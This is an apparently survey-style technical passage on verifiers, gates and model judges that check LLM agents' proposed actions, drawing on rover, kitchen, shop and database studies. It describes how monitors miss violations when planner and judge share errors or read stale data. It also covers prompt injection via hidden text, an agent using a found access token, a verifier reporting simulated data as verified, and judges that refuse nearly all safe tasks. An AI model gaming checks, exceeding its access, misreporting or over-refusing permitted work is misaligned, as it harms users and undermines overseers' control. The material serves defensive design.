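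Search-and-replace edits quote the text they are meant to change. Exact matching never changed the wrong place, because an edit failed if its quoted text was missing or appeared more than once. However, only 17.6% of edits succeeded once the file had changed. Accepting similar text raised the success rate to 97.7% but put 2.3% of edits in the wrong place without warning, and this rose to 39% for edits with two separate parts. When the program used exact matching but took the first match if the text appeared more than once, 2.0% of edits went wrong.

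Althoubi's tool, Robust-Apply, accepts an exact match only if it is unique. It accepts a similar match only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and the next-best candidate scores much lower. Otherwise it refuses the edit. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials but applied only 51% of single-part edits in changed files, compared with 98% for loose matching. A designer who adjusts these thresholds is trading off how often the verifier accepts a wrong edit against how often it refuses a correct one.

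The format of a request therefore limits what a verifier can catch. A verifier can compare quoted text with the file, but it can't do this with a line number alone. The shop could similarly require a cancellation request to include the product's name as well as the order number. If the planner mistyped the number and entered order B's instead, the name would not match and the gate would refuse the request. But the gate would still admit action 5 if the planner had chosen order B from the start, because the name and number would match.

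Althoubi states that the verifier does not judge whether the intended change is right. A correctly typed command to delete a company's database would pass all three of his command checks. The 95.8% is a share of invalid commands, so it doesn't measure how many dangerous ones the verifier would stop. He also assumes that the agent makes honest mistakes and does not try to get around the check.

### Checking each step against the steps before it

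A verifier can catch more if it tracks how each action changes the situation. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes such a verifier for household tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulated home for testing robot software. Its roughly 250 lines of ordinary code track where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding, what is open and what is switched on. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it runs, and effects, which update this record. For example, the robot can pick up an object only if it has found the object and its hand is empty.

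Suppose the planner proposes to find a potato, pick it up, go to the fridge and put the potato inside. The verifier works through the plan in order:

1. Finding the potato has no unmet precondition. The record now lists the potato as found.
2. Picking it up is allowed because the robot has found it and its hand is empty. The record now has the robot holding the potato.
3. Going to the fridge is allowed, and the record has the robot at the fridge.
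4. Putting the potato inside requires an open fridge. The record does not list the fridge as open, so the check fails.

SAGE divides each task into two to five sub-goals, and the language model writes the steps for one sub-goal at a time. When a step fails a check, the verifier stops and returns the step and the type of violation to the model, which rewrites the steps for that sub-goal. If a step fails later, during execution, the model rewrites only that sub-goal's remaining steps.

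The record comes from simulating the plan's steps, not from observing the room. If the fridge door jams and nothing reports the failure, the record will wrongly list the fridge as open, and the verifier will approve the next step based on that error. The shop's gate avoids this problem by reading the login system and the database when the request is made, although the data in them can also change before the action runs.

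In tests with 38 tasks and four language models, the gate blocked 206 actions that broke a precondition. Bui and colleagues measured the benefit by the share of steps the simulator accepted, information the verifier never receives. This share rose by 10.7 percentage points for a planner that writes the whole plan at once without checking it. For three planners with more built-in structure, including SAGE's own, it rose by 1.6 to 8.1 points, and none of these gains was statistically significant. Bui and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to these planners making fewer errors for the gate to catch.

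Bui and colleagues call the 206 blocked actions unsafe because each broke a precondition in their hand-written rules, for example by reaching for an object the robot had not located. On a real robot, such a mistake may cause damage, but more often the action just fails. Like the UNSAFE label that Xu and colleagues apply to puzzle plans, the count mostly reflects planning errors, all of which occurred in simulation.

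A test on an outside benchmark separates validity from correctness more clearly. Bui and colleagues ran SAGE with and without its verifier on 305 household tasks from the Embodied Agent Interface, which scores plans using its own model of the world. With the verifier on, plans from every language model had fewer redundant steps. Executability, a measure of whether the plans can run, rose by 3.6 and 3.7 points for the two smaller models and fell by 1.5 points for the largest. The plans' correctness did not change. Looking up the wrong order, as in the shop's action 3, is also valid in this sense because the step can run.

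### Whose rules define a violation

The preconditions in SAGE follow from the simulator's list of actions, but no such list defines what is dangerous in a kitchen. Wu and colleagues assembled 114 rules and definitions for VIRF, including 13 general rules written by hand and nine entries that define the basic actions. The other 92 began as drafts by a language model, based on about 40 safety documents, and the model had to cite the sentences behind each rule. Three experts reviewed 124 drafts over two days, accepting 63 unchanged, editing 29 and rejecting 32. Some drafts were too broad, such as a rule about liquids that should have covered only flammable ones, and others described hazards missing from the source.

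VIRF's rules describe dangerous situations instead of listing forbidden actions. One rule defines unsafe microwave use as a microwave that is on and contains a metal object. Wu and colleagues trace a seven-step plan to heat a pot, in which the robot picks up the pot, opens the microwave, puts the pot inside, closes the door and switches the microwave on. The first six steps pass. After the seventh, the verifier combines the microwave's new state, the pot's location and a general statement that pots are metal, and detects the dangerous situation. A list of forbidden actions would have missed this danger unless it banned all microwave use, because no single step is dangerous on its own.

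The planner then receives the facts that led to the refusal. In another example, a robot that is supposed to heat soup responds to these facts by pouring it into a glass bowl. Such explanations helped the planner complete 77.3% of tasks, compared with 63.4% when it was told only that the plan was invalid.

Wu and colleagues tested VIRF on 210 simulated kitchen tasks adapted from a public benchmark, SafeAgentBench. With Google's Gemini 2.5 as the planner, none of the final plans contained a hazardous action, compared with 11.9% when the same model planned without any check. However, the team largely defined what counted as hazardous for both the verifier and the test, since they wrote or approved the verifier's rules and corrected the benchmark's labels. For instance, they reasonably marked as unsafe every task that puts a whole potato or tomato in the microwave, because steam can make it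 burst.

With only the document-based rules, 11.0% of plans were hazardous, hardly better than with no check, compared with 1.0% with only the hand-written rules. A few general hand-written rules therefore provided nearly all of the protection on this benchmark. Wu and colleagues point out that SafeAgentBench leaves out many of the hazards in their documents, partly because the simulator has no raw meat and no children. The test therefore could not show whether the document-based rules would be valuable in a real kitchen.

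The results also depended on the planner. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.3% of final plans were still hazardous. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, no plans were hazardous under VIRF, but the system rejected 97.9% of the safe tasks and completed none. Any system can reach a hazard rate of zero by rejecting tasks, so Gemini's hazard rate is meaningful only because that planner also completed most of its tasks.

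These results also depend on accurate descriptions of the kitchens. A person corrected each description before the main test so that errors in recognising objects would not affect the scores. In a separate test on 30 scenes, VIRF's own image-recognition system was 76.3% accurate. If it recorded a metal bowl as ceramic, the verifier would apply the correct rule and still approve a dangerous plan.

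VIRF can query missing facts but not missing rules. Wu and colleagues give the example of a cat in a microwave. Unless a rule covers living things, the logic finds no hazard and the plan passes. *PowerLens* had a milder version of this problem. In normal use, its rules reduced violations from 17.0% to 0.59%, and the remaining violations involved combinations of settings that no rule covered.

Rules added to close such gaps can be too broad and block useful work. *MetaAct* (2026) has a language agent generate new constraints and tests each one offline by replay before putting it into use. Constraints that passed this test still had a harmful blocking rate of 6.5%, though this was well below the rate for rejected constraints.

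Nguyen's *VerAct* reports a similar perfect record on a larger scale. In this system, a language model proposes actions and a symbolic verifier checks them. Over 28,080 episodes with four models, it succeeded 80.1% of the time and broke no constraints, while guardrails based on generated code succeeded only 15.4% of the time. Language models also worked poorly as verifiers. In the abstract, Nguyen gives medication limits, financial thresholds and operational prerequisites as examples of constraints, but does not state who wrote the rules or whether the scoring used the same rules as the verifier.

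Without that information, the result of zero violations is hard to interpret. If the verifier and the scorer applied the same rules to the same facts, the result was guaranteed, as it was for the payment gate that Zhu and colleagues tested. If someone else had defined the violations, 28,080 episodes without one would be strong evidence that the true rate is below about 0.01% per episode under the same conditions. In either case, the success rate rules out the possibility that VerAct avoided violations by refusing nearly everything.

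### Two opposite meanings of "false positive"

Althoubi and Wu et al. both report false positive rates, but they use the term for opposite errors. Althoubi uses it for a valid command that the verifier flags as invalid, while Wu et al. use it for an unsafe task that the system fails to reject.

| | Bad case let through | Good case blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Althoubi, shell commands, all checks | False negative: 4.2% | False positive: 10.0% |
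| Wu and colleagues, VIRF with Gemini 2.5 | False positive: 12.1% | False negative: 20.2% |

The 10.0% false positive rate measures lost work and the 12.1% rate measures unsafe tasks accepted, so their similarity doesn't show that the systems perform about equally well. Figures within the same column don't rank the systems either, because one system checks the form of commands and the other checks kitchen plans for danger.

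VIRF's 12.1% also differs from the miss rate used for the shop because it counts tasks rather than actions. If the benchmark labels a task unsafe and the system produces a plan for it instead of rejecting it, that counts as a false positive, even if every step of the plan is harmless. VIRF can therefore accept 12.1% of unsafe tasks and still have a hazardous action rate of zero.

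## When the verifier is itself a language model

The shop's gate let the agent cancel order B because neither of its rules referred to what the customer had asked for, and VIRF would pass a plan to microwave a cat unless someone had written a rule about living things. A language model could catch both mistakes, because it can see from the conversation that the customer named order A, and it can recognise a danger that nobody wrote down. It can also apply rules that are hard to turn into code. A program can test whether an e-mail is going outside the company, but it can't easily tell whether the message reveals unpublished quarterly results.

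*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared about 150 verifiers for robots by how easy a verdict is to get and how much it reveals about the task. Across the survey, verdicts that were easier to get were less trustworthy. Fixed rules and formal methods can give strong guarantees, but only where the written criteria and the robot's estimate of its surroundings are accurate. A trained model is easy to query and covers many more tasks, but the reliability of its verdicts depends on how well it generalises beyond its training data.

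### Google's semantic governance policies

Google Cloud offers a model-based verifier to companies that run agents on its Gemini platform. The feature, called semantic governance policies, was still in preview in November 2026. An administrator writes rules in plain English, such as a ban on automatic refunds above $75, and attaches them to an agent or to one of its tools. A language model, the judge, interprets the rules each time the agent proposes a tool call. Google does not translate them into code.

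The judge receives the user's current request, the earlier conversation, the list of available tools, the company's rules and the proposed call. It tests whether the call complies with the rules and whether it matches what the user asked for, and the call must pass both tests. Under the second test, a request to summarise a calendar would not justify sending an e-mail. This test is on by default and works even if the company has written no rules.

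Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* describes Google's example of a finance agent that can read files, send e-mail and delete drafts. Its one rule is that, before the earnings announcement, unreleased results may go only to company addresses. The judge allows an e-mail to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. In a third case, the agent reads a planning document with hidden text telling it to delete some draft forecasts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

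When the judge denies a call, Google's software replaces the planner's response with a denial message, so the agent never receives a call it could run. The message contains either the judge's reason or text the company wrote in advance, and a log records the verdict and the reason. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* includes a sample setup that fails closed.

In the shop, this judge might stop action 5, since cancelling order B doesn't match a request to cancel order A. The shop's fixed gate gets its facts from the login system and the order database. The judge instead decides from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, according to Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer quoted by Help Net Security. She recommends putting any fact that a rule depends on, such as the earnings date, in the agent's instructions. If that date is wrong, the planner and the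 judge will both rely on it.

Sehrawat also warns that "because verdicts come from an LLM, which is probabilistic, they may vary." She recommends starting in dry-run mode, where the judge logs verdicts but blocks nothing, and using the policies alongside other controls. The wording of a rule can also affect the verdict, so Google Cloud advises administrators to state exact limits and not to use weak phrases such as "try to avoid". The judge does not evaluate streamed responses, which a model delivers piece by piece, so a company that needs complete mediation has to turn streaming off.

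A company can use dry-run mode to estimate both error rates on its own agent's calls before enforcing anything, as long as someone checks the logged verdicts, including the approvals. Using its own agent's calls matters because a judge's miss rate can be much higher for one planner than for another.

### When the planner and the verifier make the same mistake

The formula for unsafe executions multiplies the planner's unsafe proposal rate by the verifier's miss rate on that planner's unsafe proposals. A miss rate from a general test set can be badly wrong if the planner and the verifier tend to fail on the same cases.

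Suppose a verifier misses 5% of unsafe actions in a general test but 40% of those the shop's planner proposes. Out of 100 unsafe proposals, 40 will run, compared with the 5 expected from the general test. At the shop's unsafe proposal rate of 10%, and if steps are independent, about 87% of 50-step runs will include at least one unsafe execution, compared with an expected 22%.

Both miss rates can be accurate. Suppose the verifier misses 1% of plain violations, such as cancelling an order that clearly belongs to a stranger, and 50% of disguised ones. In a disguised violation, the customer might give the right order number and sound like the account holder but never complete the identity check. The shop then replaces its planner with one that avoids nearly all plain violations but is fooled by disguised ones as often as before. The table shows the results for 1,000 proposals.

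| | Plain violations proposed | Disguised violations proposed | Unsafe actions the verifier admits | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old planner | 92 | 8 | About 4.9 | About 5% |
| New planner | 2 | 8 | About 4.0 | About 40% |

The new planner makes 90% fewer unsafe proposals, but unsafe executions fall by less than a fifth. The verifier is unchanged, but its miss rate rose because the new planner no longer proposes the violations the verifier was good at catching. The earlier estimate that a better planner would cut the shop's unsafe execution rate to 0.08% assumed the miss rate would stay at 4%, which is optimistic if the planner and the verifier share weaknesses.

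A model judge can share a planner's errors in more ways than fixed rules can. It may be the same model as the planner or have been trained on similar data, and it often reads the same conversation. Fixed rules can also share the planner's errors, for example if both use the same wrong database entry.

### Evidence from models that check models

*VReAct* used the same 8-billion-parameter model as planner and judge, and both worked from the same tool results. The judge rejected the plan in all five runs where it reviewed one, usually objecting that the plan did not guarantee that two things were the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so rewriting the plan did not help, and the agent continued without one. Working without a plan turned out better, with success in 12 of 15 runs across the pilot's verified set-ups, compared with 1 of 12 for runs that followed a plan.

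These were mistaken refusals that did no harm. The pilot could not test whether the judge would approve the planner's mistakes, because the agent never produced a confident wrong answer. *VReAct* argues that a judge of this kind shares the planner's blind spots and is least reliable where the planner is. The argument is plausible, but the pilot does not measure how much their blind spots overlap. The paper proposes two better designs for future tests. One uses a stronger model as the judge, which would cost little because the judge makes far fewer calls than the planner. The other restricts the judge to questions for which fixed checks have already supplied the evidence.

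Nguyen reports that having language models verify their own actions lowered performance by 41%, and attributes this to temporal confusion (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%). A medical agent with these weaknesses might misjudge whether the last dose was within 24 hours or add up the day's doses wrongly. The abstract does not define performance, so the 41% could reflect mistaken refusals, missed violations or both. Ordinary code compares dates and adds numbers reliably, which is a reason to use it for those checks instead of a model judge. For example, the refund tool could enforce Google's $75 refund limit with a single comparison that gives the same answer every time.

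In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs on longer tasks, mostly answering research questions, by six systems in which several language-model agents share the work. In 44 runs, a checker approved something faulty. Of these, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with an invented fact or result, six with a garbled handoff between agents, four with a misread observation and two with a defective brief. A checker would need different information to catch each kind of fault, such as the source to catch an invented fact or the user's original request to catch a garbled handoff.

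In 68 of the 95 runs, the record already contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. In one case, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 70 runs. They based this estimate on the logs and did not rerun the tasks with such a judge.

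The 44 runs can't be used to calculate a miss rate because the sample contains only failures, which excludes any run in which a checker caught a fault and the task then succeeded. The sample also provides little evidence about safety, because in 92 of its runs no action touched a shared or outside system. The labels come from a language model, Anthropic's Claude, and no one checked how well they agreed with those of human reviewers, apart from a partial comparison on 88 runs in which people had already marked the decisive mistake. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label in 59% of those runs, although the two labels have slightly different definitions.

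Model judges may also be less reliable where safety matters most. *Guardian Angels in the Wild* presents 200 scenarios in which agents plan daily tasks and send commands to devices such as self-driving cars and insulin delivery systems. Model judges agreed with people on easy tasks but systematically overrated plans in hard, safety-critical scenarios. The abstract doesn't give the size of this error. These judges only evaluated plans and did not block them, but a verifier with the same bias would miss more unsafe plans in the hard scenarios than its average performance suggests.

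A narrower question can make checking easier. In *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes up to five actions at once and predicts the result of each one, except for actions that only gather information. After an action runs, a verifier compares the prediction with what happened, and a mismatch cancels the remaining actions. Two graduate students labelled 300 such comparisons for each of three benchmarks. On the two text benchmarks, a simple measure of similarity in meaning agreed with the students' labels almost perfectly, about as well as a language model did. On the third, a simulated household, the planner's own model compared the predictions with images, with 89% precision and 87% recall.

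Even a perfect comparison would not catch a mistake in the plan. If the shop agent predicts that order B will be cancelled and then sees that it was, the prediction matches the result, even though the customer wanted to keep order B. The check also happens after the action, too late to prevent it. Zhu, Che and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

### Two models reading the same stale record

Using a different model as the judge should reduce only the shared error that comes from the models. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, tested whether changing the model or the data it reads helps more. In one example, an agent proposes changing a database's structure, which requires approval. Someone has revoked the approval, but the agent read an outdated record that still shows it. A second model that reads the same record will also find the approval.

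Zheng and colleagues built 2,880 simulated scenarios from 48 task templates involving job schedulers, data pipelines, storage and access control. Two small models acted as planners, and every combination of verifiers judged the same saved proposals. The verifiers were Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, each with about 4 billion parameters. Qwen always made the first check, using a source that drew on the same upstream data as the planner's source. A second check followed, and the action ran only if it passed both. The table shows the miss rates on the test set's 849 unsafe proposals.

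| Second check | All faults | Shared source outdated | Every source outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, shared source | 74.2% | 91.5% | 87.4% |
| Different model, shared source | 62.9% | 81.7% | 75.3% |
| Same model, independent source | 33.3% | 9.8% | 80.5% |
| Different model, independent source | 22.9% | 7.3% | 41.4% |

Changing the model lowered the overall miss rate by 11.3 percentage points, while changing the source lowered it by 40.9. Changing the source helped most when only the shared source was outdated. It helped much less when every source was outdated, because the second source had the same kind of fault.

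On the shared source, Qwen missed 75.0% of unsafe proposals and Phi missed 63.6%. If their errors had been independent, about 48% would have gotten past both models. In fact, 62.9% did, so Qwen approved about 99% of the unsafe proposals that Phi approved. Requiring Qwen's approval as well as Phi's therefore added almost no protection over using Phi alone.

Asking the same model repeatedly did not help either. With one check by Qwen on the shared source, 33.2% of all test scenarios ended in an unsafe execution, compared with 33.3% with a majority vote over three of its answers. Voting can reduce random variation in verdicts, the problem Google warns about, but it can't correct an error the model makes in every answer.

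Some of the independent source's advantage came from stricter verdicts. When Qwen read the independent source, its false-block rate rose from 12.1% to 26.5%, and Phi's doubled to 62.8%. But strictness does not explain all of it. A single check by Qwen on the independent source led to unsafe executions in 16.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.8% when both models had to agree on the shared source. The single check also resulted in more tasks completed safely without human help (45.6% against 40.6%). However, Zheng and colleagues assume that reading the independent source costs more.

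The ordering of these results is better supported than their size, because the tasks are synthetic and the verifiers are small and often wrong even with good data. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with simple rule-based verifiers whose errors were independent by design, an independent source still reduced the miss rate from 65.9% to 22.8%. But an independent source is useful only if the verifier can interpret it. The effect disappeared in a test on questions about financial tables, where Phi rejected every answer and Qwen approved 17% of unsafe answers using the corrupted table and 20% using the correct one.

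Giving the planner the better evidence was a poor substitute for a gate. Zheng and colleagues let the planners read a second source and reconsider 192 unsafe proposals. After revision, 69.8% of the proposals were still unsafe with the independent source, compared with 92.2% with the shared source.

Even accurate evidence can become outdated between the check and the action. In a further experiment with a real database, another program changed the data after the last check in 36 test episodes. Every set-up that relied only on model verifiers carried out the same 12 unsafe actions. A fixed check of every condition, built into the database operation that performed the action, allowed none. The experiment gives only weak evidence that an independent source helps. Over all 216 episodes, the two-model vote led to unsafe actions 9.3% of the time with shared data and 5.6% with an independent read,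 but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Placing a model judge behind fixed checks

Model judges are still useful for rules that nobody has managed to write as code. The alternatives are a human reviewer or no check at all, and with no check the miss rate is 100%. A model judge that misses 40% of this planner's violations still stops the other 60%. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, the model judge even had a lower miss rate than the fixed-rule layer.

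The safest arrangement is to run the fixed checks first and let the judge block actions that pass them, but not approve actions that fail. For any given set of proposals, adding the judge then cannot increase the number of unsafe executions, however badly it errs, though it may block more safe actions. This holds only if the company keeps its fixed rules. If it deletes the $75 limit from the refund tool because the judge's instructions mention refunds, it replaces a reliable check with a less reliable one. Google presents its policies as an addition to access permissions and other fixed controls.

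Zheng and colleagues compared this arrangement with a fixed check alone. The fixed check covered the conditions that the target system could test itself, which in the database example included compatibility but not approval. With that check alone, unsafe executions occurred in 6.7% of scenarios. Adding Qwen with the independent source reduced this to 0.8%, but safe completions without human help fell from 40.7% to 31.4%, and the share of cases sent to a person rose from 41.0% to 56.2%.

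In *VReAct*, too, the judge receives only what has passed the fixed checks. In informal trials with larger models, agents gave fluent answers that their evidence did not support, and the judge rejected some that had passed every fixed check. *VReAct* also suggests using a judge during development to find missing fixed checks. In the pilot, the judge caught an answer that was only an unfilled placeholder but had passed all seven fixed checks on answers. Adding a fixed check for it took three lines of code.

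## Safety guarantees that hold whatever the planner proposes

A model judge always has some miss rate, and that rate depends on which planner's proposals it judges. A fixed check can do better, as it did in the database experiment by Zheng and colleagues. A designer can state in advance the conditions under which a verifier catches every violation of its rules. If those conditions hold, the guarantee applies whether the planner is good, bad or controlled by an attacker.

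### An argument that leaves out the planner

The guarantee rests on four conditions:

1. Every action reaches the system through the verifier, in exactly the form the verifier checked. This is complete mediation.
2. Given true facts, the verifier never admits an action that breaks one of its rules. A verifier with this property is sound.
3. The facts it uses are true at the moment of the check.
4. Nothing the rules depend on changes between the check and the execution.

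Under complete mediation, an action runs only if the verifier admits it. The verifier is sound and has true facts, so any action it admits breaks no rule in the state at the time of the check. That state does not change before the action runs, so the action breaks no rule when it runs.

The proof does not involve the planner. In the shop's formula, m is zero, as it was for the payment gate. The unsafe execution rate stays at zero whether the agent takes 50 steps or 5,000, because the proof covers each action separately and does not require the steps to be independent. If hidden text in an e-mail leads the shop agent to try cancelling strangers' orders, the gate blocks every attempt.

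The guarantee holds whatever the planner proposes, unless the planner can undermine one of the conditions, for example by editing the login records or by finding an access token on disk, as the PocketOS agent did.

These guarantees don't ensure that order A gets cancelled. A verifier that refuses every request is sound because it admits nothing, but it also blocks the customer's cancellation. With a more permissive verifier, the planner could still look up the wrong order repeatedly or cancel order B, and the verifier would admit both. To prove that the agent reaches the goal, a designer needs further conditions on what the planner proposes and on how many useful actions the verifier admits.

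A verifier can also check whether a plan reaches the goal. Qu (2026), in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning*, calls a verifier sound only if every plan it admits has preconditions that follow from observed facts and reaches the goal when the program works through the plan's effects. This guarantee about the goal covers only plans that pass, and the planner may never produce one.

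### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out exactly which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program run. His monitor examines the program's actions one at a time and ends the program if the next action would violate the policy. A later paper led by Basin (2012) summarises the result as two conditions on the policy. The sequence of actions in a run must be enough to tell whether the run complies, and a violation must be one that no later action can make up for.

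The shop's identity rule qualifies because the record of one conversation shows whether the check came before the cancellation, and a later check does not repair an earlier omission. A promise to reach a goal eventually does not qualify. For example, the shop might promise that every customer who asks for a cancellation will eventually get one. The cancellation may still come no matter how long a customer has waited, so the promise is never definitely broken and the monitor has nothing to stop.

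Some confidentiality rules do not qualify either. Suppose the agent tells strangers "I can't discuss that order" when an order number exists and "no such order" when it does not. The difference between the replies reveals which numbers are real, but a monitor that examines one conversation at a time cannot compare them.

Schneider's monitor can only stop the program. The shop's gate is a little more flexible because it blocks one action and lets the run continue. Monitors that can suppress or insert actions can enforce some policies that Schneider's monitor cannot.

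*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied the same idea to programs that learn by trial and error. A shield keeps the learner's decisions within a safety specification written in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. An algorithm builds the shield from that specification and a simplified model of the environment. The shield does not depend on the learning algorithm's inner workings, only on the inputs and outputs it monitors, the model and the specification. In the paper's experiments, shielded learners performed at least as well as unshielded ones. The main drawback is that someone has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. Research on shields continues, for example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), which concerns safety with a stated probability.

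### A lunar rover with an untrusted planner

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed a gate of this kind in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, for a rover that maintains an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. They tested it only in simulation. In their main example, a failed module has tripped a power unit, and the spare listed in the inventory is also unusable. Neighbouring units that are switched on contain working modules. Pulling one out permanently damages its connector, so flight rules require approval from Earth, which takes about five minutes. Earth is also about to set below the horizon, which will cut the communication link.

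A foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) diagnoses the fault and plans the repair. Engineers cannot verify its plans in advance because it writes them during the mission. Huang and colleagues' method, asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR), therefore treats the planner as a black box and enforces safety in the program that approves the planner's actions.

AKR classifies an action as irreversible if no sequence of the rover's reversible actions can restore the previous state. The only irreversible actions are removing a module from a powered unit and handing over cargo, which locks into place at its destination. The label describes only what the rover can undo, since a human crew could replace a damaged connector.

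The program keeps a list of statements and marks each one true, false or undecided. The list starts from trusted survey data, and after that only measurements can change it. The planner can use the inventory record to make guesses, but neither the record nor the planner's claims count as facts. If a measurement is inconclusive, perhaps because a shelf is outside the camera's view, the program marks the statement undecided again.

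A reversible action runs unless one of its preconditions is known to be false. If the rover reaches for a spare that is not in its recorded slot, it loses only a little time, and the program allows only one such unverified attempt per fact. An irreversible action runs only if every precondition is known to be true. When some are undecided, the program first takes the set of measurements that would settle them in time using the fewest resources. If no such set exists, or if operators on Earth refuse, the rover stops in a certified hold, which identifies the blocked action and includes a proof that no safe method relying on measured facts could still carry it out during the mission.

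Huang and colleagues prove three theorems about AKR, concerning safety, cost and completion:

- Safety: if measurements are accurate whenever they are conclusive, and nothing changes between the last reading and the action, every irreversible action runs with all its preconditions true. This holds for any planner and any inventory record, and no restricted action runs before Earth's approval arrives.
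- Cost: any equally safe method that relies on measured facts has to spend a certain minimum time settling the undecided preconditions. AKR spends exactly that minimum, except where a physical action could have revealed a fact more cheaply than a sensor.
- Completion: every run eventually ends with the goal verified or in a certified hold. This requires a planner that always finds a valid plan when one exists, a valid plan to find at every stage, and actions that have some chance of working and of giving a clear measurement.

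The completion theorem is the only one about reaching the goal and the only one that requires a good planner. Nobody can prove that a foundation model always finds a valid plan, so completion with a real planner has to be measured experimentally.

### What the rover experiments found

Huang and colleagues compared AKR with two older rules for admitting actions: FF-Replan, which acts on assumptions throughout, and the K-replanner, which verifies everything. The hazard figures below come from 21,000 random trials per rule with accurate observations. The times come from more detailed runs in a physics simulator, where the foundation model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash controlled a rover on nine missions, with 27 runs per rule.

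| Rule | Reversible action runs if its preconditions are | Irreversible action runs if its preconditions are | Trials with a hazardous action | Median time as a multiple of the fastest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF-Replan | Not known false | Not known false | About 7% | 1.13 |
| K-replanner | Known true | Known true | 0% | 1.50 |
| AKR | Not known false | Known true | 0% | 1.10 |

A hazardous action is an irreversible action that runs with at least one false precondition. In the random trials, Huang and colleagues replaced the planner with a search program and deliberately corrupted its plans and the inventory. At the extremes, they tampered with every plan that contained an irreversible action, or made every inventory entry false. AKR ran no hazardous actions. This result follows from the safety theorem, so the trials mainly test whether the code implements the rule correctly.

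Including trials with observation errors, 2,033 FF-Replan trials contained a hazardous action, usually because an ordinary plan did not include a measurement before the irreversible step. None of the false preconditions came from the planted planning faults. The false precondition had never been checked in 1,405 of these trials, a check had been inconclusive in 616, and a false inventory entry was the cause in 12.

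The foundation model made the same omission. Across 58 detailed runs under AKR, it proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times in normal work, and the experimenters inserted four more such proposals. AKR withheld all 23, and no run contained a hazardous action. FF-Replan carried out all 21 such proposals in its 36 runs, and eight were hazardous. Six of those eight delivered cargo onto an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground. The other 13 actions did no harm, so a gate that requires proof also withholds many harmless actions.

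In this experiment the delay was usually short. In 17 of the 19 cases where AKR took measurements before an irreversible action, it needed only one reading of a serial plate, which takes 5.7 seconds. On the mission with the occupied stand, AKR completed five of seven runs and FF-Replan completed two of nine. Preventing the mistake also helped the rover complete the task, because it could not recover from the mistake.

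Verifying everything took longer and gave no extra protection. It could even make verification impossible, because the rover can read a serial plate only with an empty gripper. When the K-replanner did not know what the gripper held, it had to verify the preconditions for putting the object down before doing so, but it had no way to verify them. It got stuck this way in 319 random trials. AKR could act on an assumption, put the object down and continue.

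AKR completed 20 of 21 runs on missions with unforeseen faults. Two conventional systems, which follow procedures and models that engineers wrote beforehand, completed none of these missions. After engineers had diagnosed the faults and revised the procedures, one system completed four of six missions and the other all six. The conventional systems were faster at routine deliveries, with median times of 464 and 471 seconds compared with AKR's 1,201. These times exclude the foundation model's computing time, because Huang and colleagues stopped the mission clock while the model ran. For the median AKR run, this computing took another 744 seconds.

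The safety result also depends on how the designers classified the actions. Picking things up and putting them down count as reversible because the definition is based on an action's intended effect. In five AKR runs, an item ended up on the ground, where the rover could not pick it up, and the planner gave up. None of these failures counts as a hazardous action. A designer who uses this method has to consider what happens when a supposedly reversible action goes wrong.

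Designers can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible. An agent can't undo the deletion of a database volume if it takes effect at once. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out a deletion requested by a program, so someone has time to cancel it before an agent's mistaken guess destroys the data.

### When the evidence is wrong

In the detailed simulations, 40 of the rover's 5,537 sensed values (0.72%) disagreed with the simulator's true state. Huang and colleagues then ran further random trials with false readings. None of 5,000 AKR trials with error rates of up to 2% contained a hazardous action, compared with two of 1,000 at 5% and four of 1,000 at 10%. Hazardous actions were rare because a wrong reading is dangerous only if it makes a false precondition of an irreversible action look true.

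Each error in these trials was independent of the others. On the Moon, a long shadow could spoil many readings at once. Huang and colleagues leave such linked errors for future work. The 0.72% rate also comes from their simulator, and a real rover's rate might differ.

Qu bounds the chance that a sound verifier wrongly approves a plan when its evidence is imperfect. If each fact the verifier relies on is wrong with no more than a known probability, that chance is at most the sum of those probabilities. For a cancellation that depends on two records, each wrong at most 0.1% of the time, the bound is 0.2%. The bound holds even if the errors are correlated, but it depends on the planner, because the error rates have to apply to the cases the planner proposes. A record system may be wrong for one order in a thousand on average, but an attacker who knows which order is wrong can make the agent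 propose cancelling that one.

Digital signatures protect against forged evidence, but an authorized signer can still sign a false claim. Zhu and colleagues, whose payment gate blocked every invalid proof, also tested this case. They define the authority cut as the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to produce a valid proof of a false claim. It is one if a single signature is enough, and two if the rule requires two signatures out of three.

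They ran this check on 80 synthetic tasks with Llama 4 Maverick. No false claim led to the protected action when the number of compromised signers was below the authority cut, but every false claim did once the number reached it. Only Llama had passed the preliminary tests, which selected partly for the behaviour under study, so the result illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how other models behave. The gate's part in the result does not depend on the model, because the gate checks the signatures and not whether the claim is true.

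Requiring more signatures makes a false proof harder to produce, as long as the signers keep their keys separately. If one administrator stores two of the keys, one break-in is enough to forge both signatures. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining signatures with an independent check of the facts, but did not test this. The shop's gate already does something similar when it looks up the owner of an order, but the database it reads can also be wrong or out of date.

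### Missing rules and harmful combinations

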